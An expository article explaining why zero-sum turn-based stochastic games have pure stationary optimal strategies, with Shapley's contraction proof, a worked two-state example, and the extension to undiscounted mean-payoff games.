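# Pure optimal strategies in zero-sum turn-based stochastic games: why they exist and how they are computed

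## What is a turn-based zero-sum stochastic game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A turn-based zero-sum stochastic game is a mathematical model of two opponents who make decisions one at a time, in circumstances that depend partly on chance. The game is always in one of finitely many states. In each state, one of the players chooses an action, one player pays the other, and the next state is drawn at random with odds that depend on the action. Play never ends, and a discount factor makes later payments count for less than earlier ones. "Zero-sum" means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the wider class to which these games belong, in which both players may act at the same time. Shapley's theorem implies that in a turn-based game each player has an optimal strategy that needs neither randomness nor memory. Finding such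 a strategy quickly turned out to be much harder than proving that it exists, and the first algorithm that is efficient for every discount factor dates only from November 2026.

Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists work with stochastic games, according to the overview in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. Operations researchers mostly use the one-player version, the Markov decision process, for planning under uncertainty. In program verification, the second player represents whatever the designer cannot control. Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices are Easy to Solve*, describe a hardware component as a game between its software driver and the environment, with random moves modeling failures. A good strategy for the driver minimizes the probability of an error state whatever the environment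 does.

### The rules

The game has two players, Max and Min. It has n states, each belonging to one of the players, and m actions in total, with at least one at every state. Each action has a reward, which Min pays Max when the state's owner plays the action (a negative reward is a payment from Max to Min), and a probability distribution over the states, from which the next state is drawn. The game also has a discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, define the game in the same way, except that they use costs, which Min tries to minimize, instead of rewards.

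Some definitions also include chance states, which neither player controls. In the lecture notes *Simple Stochastic Games* (Zielonka, 2018), these states belong to "nature", and the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution. This doesn't make the model more general, because a chance state is equivalent to a state with a single action, which can be assigned to either player. However, moving a lottery out of an action and into its own chance state adds a step to the play, so everything that follows is discounted by an extra factor of γ.

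A play starts at some state. The owner picks an action, Min pays the reward r₀, and the random draw produces the next state, where its owner picks an action with reward r₁, and so on. Both players see the current state and everything that has happened so far. For the whole infinite play Max receives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Max tries to maximize the expected value of this sum, and Min tries to minimize it. The sum is always finite because, if every reward is between −M and M, the absolute value of the sum is at most M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1−γ).

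One can think of γ as an interest rate in disguise, but there is a second reading that is often more useful. Suppose that after every step the game continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1−γ. Then the payment r₁ happens with probability γ, the payment r₂ with probability γ², and the expected plain total, with no discounting at all, is exactly the sum above. This is close to how Shapley set the problem up. As Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, explains, every choice of actions in the 1953 model carries some positive probability of ending the game, and that probability may vary with the state and the actions. A single discount factor is the special case in which it is 1−γ everywhere. (Games without discounting, which score a play by its long-run average reward or by whether it reaches a target state, need separate treatment.)

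### A game with two states

The following game is small enough to work through by hand. The discount factor is γ = 1/2.

| State | Owner | Action | Min pays Max | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Max | stay | 1 | A |
| A | Max | gamble | 0 | A or B, probability 1/2 each |
| B | Min | pay | 6 | A |
| B | Min | delay | 4 | B |

At A, Max can receive 1 for certain, or forgo it for a 1/2 probability of moving to B. At B, Min can give Max 6 and leave, or give Max 4 and stay for the next step.

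Suppose play starts at A, Max gambles for a payment of 0, and the draw moves the game to B. Min delays, which costs 4 and keeps the game at B, and then pays 6 to return to A. From then on Max stays, collecting 1 at every step. The discounted total is 0 + 4/2 + 6/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 2 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 3.75. If the first draw had left the game at A and Max had stayed from then on, the total would have been 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

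### Strategies

A strategy specifies how one player chooses an action in every situation where that player may have to move. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, use the broadest definition, in which a strategy is a procedure, possibly randomised, that selects an action given the whole history of the play. A pure strategy never randomises, whereas a mixed strategy may. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, so the player uses the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, on every visit to that state.

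Neither restriction implies the other. In the play above, Min delayed on the first visit to B and paid on the second, which is consistent with the strategy "delay once, then always pay". That strategy is pure but not stationary, because it depends on the history. "Toss a coin on every visit and pay if it lands heads" is stationary but mixed. "Always pay" is both pure and stationary, and computer scientists often call such a strategy positional.

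A general strategy is an infinite object, since there are infinitely many possible histories and the rule has to cover them all. A pure stationary strategy is just a list with one action for each of the player's states. In the example Max has two of them, "stay" and "gamble", and Min has two, "pay" and "delay", so there are four pairs:

- stay and pay
- stay and delay
- gamble and pay
- gamble and delay

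Once both players have fixed a pure stationary strategy, no decisions remain, and the expected payoffs follow from linear equations. For example, suppose the players choose gamble and delay, and let x and y be the expected payoffs from A and B. A play from B gives 4 and returns to B, with later payoffs discounted by half, so y = 4 + y/2 and y = 8. A play from A gives 0 and then moves to A or B with equal probability, so x = (1/2)(x/2 + y/2) and x = 8/3. In general there are n equations in n unknowns, and Hansen and colleagues use the fact that they always have exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

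### Value, optimal strategies and equilibrium

How well a player can do against a good opponent depends on what the player can secure against every opposing strategy, not on the payoff of one pair of strategies. A strategy of Max guarantees g from a state if the expected payoff from that state is at least g against every strategy of Min. A strategy of Min holds Max to h from a state if the expected payoff is at most h against every strategy of Max. In the example, Max can guarantee 2 from A by always staying, because Min never gets to move and the payoff is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

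If Max has a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least g, and Min has one that limits it to at most h, then g ≤ h, because the payoff must satisfy both bounds when they play these strategies. *Games on Graphs*, a textbook on such games by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), expresses Max's best guarantee as sup inf (Max commits first and Min replies) and Min's best limit as inf sup (Min commits first and Max replies). When the two are equal, that number is the value of the state. They can differ in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors with only pure strategies, where whoever commits first loses. Shapley's theorem rules out such a gap in turn-based discounted games, even if both players use only pure stationary strategies.

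An optimal strategy for Max guarantees the value, and an optimal strategy for Min prevents Max from getting more than the value. Gurvich and Miltersen require the same strategy to do this from every starting state. A game can have a value without having optimal strategies. In some games Max can guarantee any amount below the value but not the value itself, and for these Bertrand and colleagues define ε-optimal strategies, which come within ε of the value.

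Economists more often describe the solution of a game as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a pair of optimal strategies, and Hansen and colleagues define optimality this way. To see why the two are the same, suppose a pair is in equilibrium with payoff p. Max cannot get more than p against Min's strategy, so that strategy holds Max to at most p. Min cannot push the payoff below p against Max's strategy, so that strategy guarantees Max at least p. Max can never guarantee more than the amount Min can hold Max to, so p must be the value and both strategies are optimal. Conversely, if both strategies are optimal, the payoff when they are played against each other is the value, and neither player can improve on it alone.

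It follows that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, and that any optimal strategy of Max forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of Min. Neither property holds in general when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

### What a solver has to produce

"Solving" a game can mean any of three tasks. Gurvich and Miltersen ask for a pair of optimal pure stationary strategies. One could also ask for the value of every state, or only whether the value of a given state is at least t. In the example, the answer to this last question for state A and t = 2 is yes, by the guarantee just given.

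For these games, an efficient method for any one of the three problems, even the yes-or-no question, yields efficient methods for the other two. Optimal strategies give the values through the n linear equations. Yes-or-no answers give the values through binary search. Each answer halves the interval in which the value can lie, so precision ε takes about log(1/ε) questions. The search can also find the exact value, because the value solves linear equations whose coefficients are fractions, which limits its denominator to at most some number D. Two different fractions with denominators of at most D are at least 1/D² apart, so a short enough interval contains only one candidate.

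Repeated halving can also find optimal strategies, given a way to compute values. The procedure deletes half of the actions at one of Max's states and computes the values again. If they have not changed, an optimal action is still among those left. If some value has dropped, the procedure restores the deleted half and discards the other. Bertrand and colleagues count about n·log(m/n) value computations to find all of a player's choices.

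### Input length and running time

A method's efficiency depends on how its running time compares with the size of the problem, for which the standard measure is the input length, the number of bits needed to write the game down. Gurvich and Miltersen assume that all the numbers are fractions of whole numbers. Each action needs a reward and n probabilities, and the game needs one γ, so there are m(n+1)+1 fractions, or 13 for the two-state example. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of elementary steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the input length.

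A discount factor very close to 1 can be written in few bits. The fraction γ = 999,999/1,000,000 takes only 40 bits in binary, 20 for each of its two numbers, but 1/(1−γ), the average number of steps before the game stops in the stopping interpretation, is a million. Each further bit in the numerator and denominator can double 1/(1−γ). If an algorithm's running time is proportional to 1/(1−γ), this factor is a constant when γ is fixed, for example at 1/2 or 0.9, but can grow exponentially with the input length when γ is part of the input.

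Strongly polynomial time is a stricter standard. As Bertrand and colleagues define it, the number of arithmetic operations must be bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, however long those numbers are. For a game, this means a polynomial in n and m that doesn't depend on the number of digits in the rewards or on how close γ is to 1. The definition also limits memory to a polynomial in the input length in bits. Otherwise an algorithm could do a huge amount of work in a few operations on enormous numbers. For example, starting with 2 and squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which takes more than 2ⁿ bits to write down. Solving n linear equations by elimination is strongly polynomial, provided one keeps the fractions in lowest terms.

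Shapley's theorem gives one algorithm immediately. Some pair of pure stationary strategies is optimal, and there are finitely many pairs, so a computer can test each for equilibrium. The four pairs in the example take a few minutes to test on paper. In general, the number of pairs is the product of the numbers of actions at all the states, so it is exponential in n when every state has at least two actions. A game with 100 states and two actions at each takes 20,201 fractions to write down, but it has 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion pairs every second would need about forty trillion years to test them all.

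## Why do discounted games have pure stationary optimal strategies?

Testing every pair of pure stationary strategies solves a game only if one of those pairs is guaranteed to be optimal, and it isn't obvious that one is. Min might do better by delaying a different number of times on each visit to B, or by tossing coins so that Max can't predict the next move, and the search would miss such strategies. The proof that neither helps goes back to Shapley's 1953 paper, whose theorem covers a wider class of games but has a weaker conclusion, because optimal strategies in that class may have to randomise.

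### What Shapley proved

Shapley introduced the first general dynamic model of a game. Play moves from position to position by "transition probabilities controlled jointly by the two players" (reprinted in Neyman and Sorin, 2003). At each position, the first player picks a row of a table and the second picks a column, each without knowing the other's choice. The second player pays the first the amount in the chosen cell. The game then either stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that depend on the cell.

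The game has finitely many positions, rows and columns, and every cell has a positive probability of stopping the game, so the expected total payment is finite.

John von Neumann had already proved that every finite matrix game (one table of payments, one simultaneous choice) has a value if the players may use mixed strategies. That theorem doesn't apply directly here, since a play can last arbitrarily long, so Shapley applied it to one position at a time. He proved that every position has a value, and that these values are the only solution of a system of equations. In these equations, the value of a position equals the value of a matrix game whose entries are the immediate payment plus the expected value of the next position. He also proved that each player has an optimal strategy that is stationary.

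These stationary strategies are mixed in general. If the players repeat rock-paper-scissors until chance stops the game, the optimal stationary strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. A player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. According to *Finite-Step Algorithms*, pure stationary strategies are adequate only for "some very special classes of stochastic games".

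Turn-based games are one of these classes. In Shapley's terms, each of their tables has a single row or a single column, so the player choosing from it takes the best number and has no reason to randomise. Shapley's applications include discounting, which is the case of equal stopping probabilities, and games in which the second player never has a choice, which are dynamic programming problems (now called Markov decision processes).

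The pure result therefore follows from the 1953 theorem. It can also be proved directly, without von Neumann's theorem.

### The optimality equations

Suppose someone hands the players a guess w, which is a list with one number w(u) for each state u, meant as an estimate of how much the game is worth from there. An action a has a reward r(a) and leads to state u with probability p(u|a). Under the guess, the worth of the action is

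r(a) + γ · Σ p(u|a) w(u),

where the sum runs over all states u. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected estimate of the next state. The optimality equations for a list v are

v(s) = the largest worth of any action at s, if Max owns s,
v(s) = the smallest worth of any action at s, if Min owns s,

with all worths computed from v itself. There is one equation per state, and the unknowns appear on both sides.

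In the two-state game with γ = 1/2, write x for the value of A and y for the value of B. Then

x = max(1 + x/2, x/4 + y/4)
y = min(6 + x/2, 4 + y/2).

The entries in the first line are "stay" and "gamble", and those in the second are "pay" and "delay".

It is not yet clear that this system has a solution, that the solution is unique, or that it is related to what the players can secure in an infinite game. To settle these questions, we treat the right-hand sides as a map T, the Shapley operator, which takes a list w of estimates, one for each state, and returns a new list Tw. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin describes it as the value of a game played once, with the estimate at the new state added to the payoff. Sorin's version has no separate discount factor, whereas here the estimate is multiplied by γ before it is added. A solution of the optimality equations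 is a fixed point of T, meaning a list v with Tv = v.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The operator T brings any two guesses w and w′ closer together. The distance d between them is the largest difference in any single state, which is the maximum norm of w − w′.

For any action, the reward is the same under both guesses, so it cancels when we subtract one worth from the other. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences w(u) − w′(u), with the probabilities p(u|a) as weights. Each difference is at most d in absolute value and the weights add up to 1, so the two worths differ by at most γd.

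In a state that Max owns, T returns the largest worth of any action. Let a be the best action under w. Action a is worth at most γd less under w′, and the best action under w′ is worth at least as much as a, so the maximum under w′ is at most γd below the maximum under w. Exchanging w and w′ gives the opposite bound, and the same argument works for minima. Hence Tw and Tw′ differ by at most γd in every state, which means that T is a contraction in the maximum norm with factor γ.

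For example, the guesses (0, 0) and (2, 8) for A and B are 8 apart. With γ = 1/2, T sends them to (1, 4) and (2.5, 7), which are 3 apart, within the limit of 4.

The choice of distance matters here. Suppose 100 states all lead to the same state A, and two guesses differ by 1 at A and agree elsewhere. After one update, they differ by γ at all 100 states. The Euclidean distance between them goes from 1 to 10γ, which is an increase when γ > 0.1, while the largest single difference shrinks from 1 to γ.

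Kalogiannis gives the corresponding argument for simultaneous moves. The value of a matrix game replaces the maximum or minimum, and the proof still works because changing each entry of a matrix by at most some amount changes the value by at most that amount. The contraction factor there is 1 minus the smallest stopping probability.

Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem completes the step. Start from any guess w₀ and apply T again and again. If the first application moves the guess by a distance d, the second moves it by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. All the moves from the k-th application of T onwards add up to at most γᵏ⁻¹d/(1−γ), which goes to zero, so the sequence converges to some list v. Because T never pushes nearby lists apart, it sends v to the limit of the same sequence, which is v itself. There can't be a second fixed point, because T would leave the distance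 between the two unchanged and would also have to shrink it by the factor γ, which is possible only if the distance is zero. (Iterating T on a computer is also the oldest algorithm for these games, but how fast it converges is a separate matter.)

The argument fails at γ = 1. If a state has one action, which gives reward 1 and returns to the same state, its equation is v = 1 + v, which has no solution. If the reward is 0, the equation is v = v, which holds for every v.

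### From the solution to a strategy

Let v be the unique solution. Let σ be a pure stationary strategy that plays an action with the largest worth under v at each of Max's states, and let τ be a pure stationary strategy that plays an action with the smallest worth under v at each of Min's states. We claim that, from every starting state s, σ guarantees Max at least v(s) and τ holds Max to at most v(s).

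Fix any strategy of Min, possibly randomized and history-dependent. Suppose the players stop after k steps and Min pays γᵏv(u) in place of the remaining payments, where u is the state they have reached. Let E(k) be the expected total, including this final payment. When k = 0, the final payment is the only one, so E(0) = v(s).

Now compare breaking off after k+1 steps with breaking off after k. The payments in the first k steps are the same. At the state u that follows, the earlier break gives Max γᵏv(u). The later one gives Max γᵏ times the worth of the action that the owner of u plays. There are two cases:

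- If Max owns u, σ plays an action with worth exactly v(u), and nothing changes.
- If Min owns u, v(u) is the smallest worth of any action there, so every action has a worth of at least v(u).

In the second case, every action available to Min has a worth of at least v(u), so the bound holds even if Min's choice depends on the history. If Min randomizes, the expected worth is an average of these worths, so it is also at least v(u). So E(k+1) is at least E(k), and therefore E(k) is at least v(s) for every k.

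The real game has no settlement and goes on forever. If all rewards lie between −M and M, the payments after step k total at most γᵏM/(1−γ) in absolute value. The settlement has the same bound, because the equations imply that every v(u) lies between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ). Replacing the settlement with the actual continuation therefore changes the expected total by at most 2γᵏM/(1−γ). Max's expected payoff in the real game is thus at least v(s) − 2γᵏM/(1−γ) for every k. Since the subtracted term tends to 0 as k grows, the payoff is at least v(s).

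Exchanging the roles of the players shows that τ holds Max to at most v(s). So v(s) is the value of state s, and both strategies are optimal from every starting state. Bertrand and colleagues call results of this kind positional determinacy.

Kalogiannis's account of Shapley's proof uses the same device for simultaneous moves, with a game that ends at step t and a surplus that the players settle at the end. Takahashi extended Shapley's game to let both players use non-stationary strategies and likewise found that this doesn't change the value. Zielonka follows the expected value of the current state along a play in games without discounting. Those games lack the shrinking factor γᵏ, so showing that the leftover disappears takes a further argument.

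The proof also covers strategies that are only nearly optimal. If Max always plays an action whose value is within ε of the best, the discounted losses at successive steps are at most ε, γε, γ²ε and so on, so the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ). *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives this bound for simultaneous moves as well. For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each decision can reduce Max's total payoff by as much as 1.

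The theorem also applies when only one player has choices. If Max commits to a stationary strategy, pure or mixed, Min faces a Markov decision process, since Max's states no longer involve any choice. Min therefore has a pure stationary best reply, so Max can work out what the strategy guarantees by considering only Min's pure stationary strategies.

### Where the purity comes from

The construction of σ and τ is the only step that removes the need for randomization. Max needs an action whose worth equals the maximum over a finite list, and at least one action attains it. Mixing actions gives a weighted average of the entries, which cannot exceed the maximum.

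When both players move at the same time, Max can't simply pick the action with the highest value, because the value of each action depends on what Min chooses. Max has to solve a matrix game, and its solution may require mixing. The rest of the proof still holds, including the contraction and the settlement argument, so Shapley's theorem gives optimal strategies that are stationary but need not be pure.

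An optimal strategy may also fail to exist if a state has infinitely many actions. For example, suppose that in some state Max can name any whole number j ≥ 1, receives 1 − 1/j, and returns to the same state. Max can get a discounted total as close as desired to 1/(1−γ), but no strategy reaches it. The state therefore has value 1/(1−γ), but Max has no optimal strategy.

The reason players don't need memory is different. An action's value depends on its reward and on where it leads, and earlier events don't affect either one. Past payments are already fixed, and at step k discounting multiplies the value of every option by the same γᵏ, so neither changes which option is best.

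### The solution of the two-state game

For the example at γ = 1/2, suppose the larger entry at A is "gamble" and the smaller entry at B is "pay". The equations become x = x/4 + y/4 and y = 6 + x/2. The first gives y = 3x. Substituting this into the second gives 3x = 6 + x/2, so x = 12/5 and y = 36/5.

To check this candidate, we compare the other two actions. At A, "stay" is worth 1 + 6/5 = 11/5, less than the 12/5 from gambling. At B, "delay" is worth 4 + 18/5 = 38/5, more than the 36/5 from paying. Both equations hold, so the values are 12/5 at A and 36/5 at B. Max's optimal strategy is always to gamble, and Min's is always to pay.

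The other three pairs all fail the same test:

| Pair | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, pay | 2 | 7 | Max, to "gamble" (worth 9/4) |
| stay, delay | 2 | 8 | Max, to "gamble" (5/2), and Min, to "pay" (7) |
| gamble, pay | 12/5 | 36/5 | nobody |
| gamble, delay | 8/3 | 8 | Min, to "pay" (22/3) |

The theorem also covers all the strategies that the table leaves out. Suppose Max always gambles, and Min delays once, then always pays. From the first visit to B, Max gets 4 + (1/2)(36/5) = 38/5. The payoff x from A then satisfies x = x/4 + (38/5)/4, so x = 38/15, or about 2.53. If Min instead tosses a coin on every visit and pays on heads, the payoff from A is 5/2. Both are worse for Min than the 2.4 from always paying.

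The bound for nearly optimal strategies is exact in this game. At A, "stay" is worth 1/5 less than "gamble", so always staying loses at most (1/5)/(1−1/2) = 2/5. It loses exactly this much, since it guarantees 2 instead of 12/5.

### How the solution depends on the discount factor

If γ is small, the current payment matters much more than where the game goes next. Max should then take 1 rather than 0, and Min should pay 4 rather than 6, even though this keeps the game in B, where payments are higher. If γ is closer to 1, Max should take 0 for a chance of reaching B, and Min should pay 6 to leave B.

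Solving the equations for general γ shows that the switch happens at γ = 0.4. Under "stay" and "delay", the payoffs are x = 1/(1−γ) at A and y = 4/(1−γ) at B. At A, "gamble" is worth γ(x+y)/2 = (5γ/2)/(1−γ), which doesn't beat "stay" when 5γ/2 ≤ 1, or γ ≤ 0.4. At B, "pay" is worth 6 + γx = 6 + γ/(1−γ), so "delay" is at least as good for Min when 4 ≤ 6(1−γ) + γ = 6 − 5γ, which is again γ ≤ 0.4.

Under "gamble" and "pay" the solution is

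x = 6γ / ((1−γ)(2+γ)) and y = 6(2−γ) / ((1−γ)(2+γ)).

"Gamble" is at least as good as "stay" if x ≥ 1 + γx, that is, if x ≥ 1/(1−γ). Substituting the formula for x gives 6γ ≥ 2 + γ, so γ ≥ 0.4. "Pay" is at least as good as "delay" if y ≤ 4/(1−γ), which gives 12 − 6γ ≤ 8 + 4γ, so again γ ≥ 0.4.

So "stay" and "delay" are optimal when γ < 0.4, and "gamble" and "pay" are optimal when γ > 0.4. The values at A and B are 1.25 and 5 at γ = 0.2, and about 18.6 and 22.8 at γ = 0.9. The optimal actions switch at γ = 0.4, but the values don't jump there, since both formulas give 5/3 at A and 20/3 at B.

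Both players switch at the same γ only because of the numbers in this example. If "pay" cost 7 instead of 6, Max would still start gambling at γ = 0.4, but Min would keep delaying until γ = 6/11, so the optimal pair between these two thresholds would be "gamble" and "delay".

### When there are several optimal strategies

At γ = 0.4, the two actions at A have equal value, as do the two at B. All four pairs are therefore optimal, so each gives the value of the game, which is 5/3 from A and 20/3 from B.

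When actions tie, Max can also combine optimal pure stationary strategies state by state. A strategy that copies one of them in some states and another in the rest is optimal too, because a pure stationary strategy is optimal exactly when it plays, in every state, an action with the best worth under v. The settlement argument shows that all such strategies are optimal. Conversely, suppose that at state s Max's strategy plays an action worth δ > 0 less than the best, and that Min replies with τ. After the first step Max gets at most the value of the next state, since τ limits Max to at most the value from every state. The payoff from s is then at most v(s) − δ, so the strategy isn't optimal. The choices in different states are therefore independent, and a game with three tied best actions in each of ten Max states has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 optimal pure stationary strategies for Max.

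Max can also randomise among tied actions, or alternate between them from one visit to the next, because the settlement argument only requires that each action be a best one when Max plays it. If the starting state is fixed, a strategy with memory can be optimal even if it sometimes plays an inferior action. In the example at γ = 1/2, the strategy "gamble until Min delays for the first time, and from then on always stay" is optimal from A, although "stay" is the inferior action. Once Max has switched to staying, Min's best action from B is to pay, which gives Max 7. A first delay therefore gives Max at least 4 + 7/2 = 7.5 from B, more than the 7.2 that Min could have held Max to by paying, so delaying is a mistake for Min even though Max plays the inferior action afterwards.

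## Do pure optimal strategies survive when the future is not discounted?

In the proof above, discounting kept the total payment finite and made the Shapley operator a contraction. Many problems have no natural discount factor, though. A web server should handle its millionth request as well as its first, and a player who wants to reach a target may not care how long it takes. Pure stationary optimal strategies still exist in these games, but proving this took twelve years, and one proof along the way was wrong.

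### Two ways to score an endless play

Without discounting, the rewards usually add up to infinity, so the obvious score is the average reward per step. Computer scientists call a game scored this way a mean-payoff game. The average after T steps, (r₀ + … + r_{T−1})/T, may not converge as T grows. For example, if the rewards are 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times, and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

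The liminf of the averages is the lowest level they keep returning to, here 1/3, and the limsup is the highest, here 2/3. Gurvich and Miltersen define Max's payoff as the liminf, whereas Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, use the limsup. The proof below gives the same value and the same optimal strategies under both definitions.

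In a reachability game, Max receives 1 if the play ever visits a target state and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the probability of reaching the target. This is a special case of the long-run average payoff. We can make the play stay at the target once it arrives, with a reward of 1 at every step, and give every other action a reward of 0. The long-run average is then 1 if the play reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

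### What goes wrong at γ = 1

When γ = 1, adding a constant to every entry of a guess adds the same constant to every entry of its update, so the contraction argument fails.

Without discounting, a player who always chooses an action leading to the highest value may also fail to play optimally. Suppose Max has a state P with two actions. "Go" pays 0 and leads to a state Q that pays 1 forever, and "wait" pays 0 and returns to P. The best long-run average from P is 1, since Max can go at once. Both actions therefore lead to a state of value 1, yet a player who always waits gets 0. Any finite delay leaves the average unchanged, but waiting forever does not. With discount factor γ, P is worth γ/(1−γ) and waiting once lowers Max's payoff by γ, so "wait" does not attain the maximum in the optimality equation.

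### Gillette's claim and its repair

In *Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities* (1957), Gillette dropped Shapley's requirement of a positive stopping probability and scored plays by their long-run average payoff. According to *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024), Gillette found a simultaneous-move game, later known as the Big Match, in which memoryless strategies are not good enough, and then turned to turn-based games. Gillette claimed that both players have pure stationary optimal strategies in these games.

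The claim was correct, but according to Gimbert and Kelmendi its proof relied on a false variant of a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood. The actual theorem relates long-run averages to discounted sums as γ tends to 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ makes the two comparable, since a reward of 1 at every step then gives a value of 1 under both.

The average reward and the rescaled discounted sum can disagree when the average doesn't converge. If the rewards are alternating blocks of 0s and 1s that double in length, the rescaled discounted sum stays within 0.003 of 1/2 once γ is close to 1, while the average keeps oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3. An opponent with memory can produce such sequences, so a proof can't simply replace averages with discounted sums.

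*Stochastic Games with Perfect Information and Time Average Payoff* (Liggett and Lippman, 1969) repaired the argument. Its proof combines strategies that are optimal for every γ near 1 with a boundedness result due to Brown.

### One pair for every discount factor near 1

When a game's states, actions, rewards and probabilities are fixed and both players choose pure stationary strategies, the payoffs solve n linear equations whose coefficients depend only on γ. By Cramer's rule, the payoff from each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 6γ/((1−γ)(2+γ)) in the two-state game.

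Two different ratios of polynomials agree at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many strategy pairs and states, the payoff curves cross only finitely often. Let γ* be the last crossing point below 1. Between γ* and 1, the order of the pairs' payoffs from each state does not change.

At any one discount factor in that interval, some pure stationary pair (σ*, τ*) is optimal by the theorem for discounted games, so neither player gains by switching to another pure stationary strategy. Since the order of the payoffs is the same throughout the interval, this remains true of the same pair for every γ between γ* and 1. A player who faces a stationary strategy always has a pure stationary best reply, so no other strategy helps either, and the pair is optimal throughout the interval. This property is called Blackwell optimality, after the statistician David Blackwell.

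How close to 1 is close enough? Gurvich and Miltersen worked out a threshold that always suffices,

1 − 1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²)),

where M is the largest whole number in the fractions that describe the game. For the two-state game, with n = 2 and M = 6, this is 1 − 1/859,963,392. The true threshold there is 0.4, so the bound can be extremely cautious. It can't be improved to something harmless in general, though. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, cite an example by Boros and colleagues with one player and one chance state in which the required discount factor is exponentially close to 1.

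### From discounted sums to averages

It remains to show that (σ*, τ*) is optimal for the average, against opponents who may use memory and randomness.

Let v(s) be the discounted value of state s, which now depends on γ. If all rewards lie between −M and M, then (1−γ)v(s) also lies between −M and M. A ratio of polynomials that is bounded in this way has the form

v(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + (terms that vanish as γ tends to 1).

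Here g(s) will turn out to be the long-run average, and h(s) measures the advantage of starting in s rather than elsewhere.

The optimality equations imply that, for every action a that Min has at a state s, v(s) is at most r(a) + γ · Σ p(u|a) v(u). Substitute the formula for v, multiply by 1−γ and let γ tend to 1. The result is

(1) g(s) ≤ Σ p(u|a) g(u).

If (1) holds with equality, the large terms cancel apart from one leftover g(s), and the next order gives

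(2) g(s) + h(s) ≤ r(a) + Σ p(u|a) h(u).

If (1) is strict, (2) may fail. Replacing h by h + Kg for a large enough constant K fixes this. The change raises the right side of (2) by more than the left wherever (1) is strict, and it does not affect whether (2) holds where (1) is an equality. There are finitely many actions, so one K works for all of them. At Max's states, the actions of σ* satisfy (1) and (2) with equality.

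Suppose Max plays σ* and Min plays any strategy. By (2), the expected reward at each step is at least g(s) + h(s) minus the expected h of the next state. When these bounds are summed over T steps, all the h terms cancel except the first and the last. By (1), the expected g of the current state never falls. The expected total reward is therefore at least T·g(s₀) − 2H, where s₀ is the starting state and H is the largest absolute value of h. Dividing by T shows that the expected average reward is at least g(s₀) − 2H/T, which tends to g(s₀) as T grows.

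This bounds the expected average at each time T, but Max receives the liminf of the averages along the actual play, and the expectation of that liminf could be lower. Two standard facts of probability extend the bound to the liminf. A bounded quantity that never falls in expectation converges with probability 1, so g of the current state converges along almost every play. By a version of the law of large numbers, the average of the random differences between actual and expected amounts in (2) tends to zero with probability 1. So with probability 1 the liminf of the averages is at least the limit of g along the play, and the expectation of that limit is at least g(s₀).

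The same argument for Min, with the inequalities reversed, shows that under τ* even the limsup is at most g(s₀) in expectation. So g(s₀) is the value under either definition, and both strategies are optimal.

The same theorem has other proofs. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) arranges the average payoffs of all pairs of pure stationary strategies in a matrix and proves that the matrix has a pure saddle point, an entry that is best in its column for one player and best in its row for the other.

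### The two-state game without discounting

In the running example, "gamble" and "pay" are optimal for every γ above 0.4, so they are also optimal for the average payoff. Under this pair, half of the steps from A lead to B, and every step from B leads back to A. In the long run the game is at A 2/3 of the time, where Max gets 0, and at B 1/3 of the time, where Max gets 6, so the average payoff is 2 from either starting state.

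| Pair | Average from A | Average from B | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, pay | 1 | 1 | Max, to "gamble" |
| stay, delay | 1 | 4 | Max, to "gamble" (from A), and Min, to "pay" (from B) |
| gamble, pay | 2 | 2 | nobody |
| gamble, delay | 4 | 4 | Min, to "pay" |

The rescaled discounted values approach the average from below at A and from above at B. They are 1.86 at A and 2.28 at B when γ = 0.9, and 1.99 and 2.03 when γ = 0.99.

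Expanding the formulas for the values gives h = −4/3 at A and 8/3 at B. If Min delays once at B, the right side of (2) is 4 + 8/3 = 20/3, compared with 14/3 for paying, so the delay makes Min worse off by 2 in total. This one-time loss does not change the long-run average. Min could delay a million times, then always pay, and still be optimal for the average. Blackwell optimality is stricter and rules out such delays.

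### Games without chance

In *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games* (1979), Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski gave a proof for games without chance that doesn't use discounting. Two players alternately move a pawn along the arrows of a finite graph, and each arrow carries a number. The minimiser loses the limsup of the running average of these numbers and the maximiser wins only the liminf, so the game isn't zero-sum as defined. They proved that there is still one number v that each player can secure with a pure stationary strategy.

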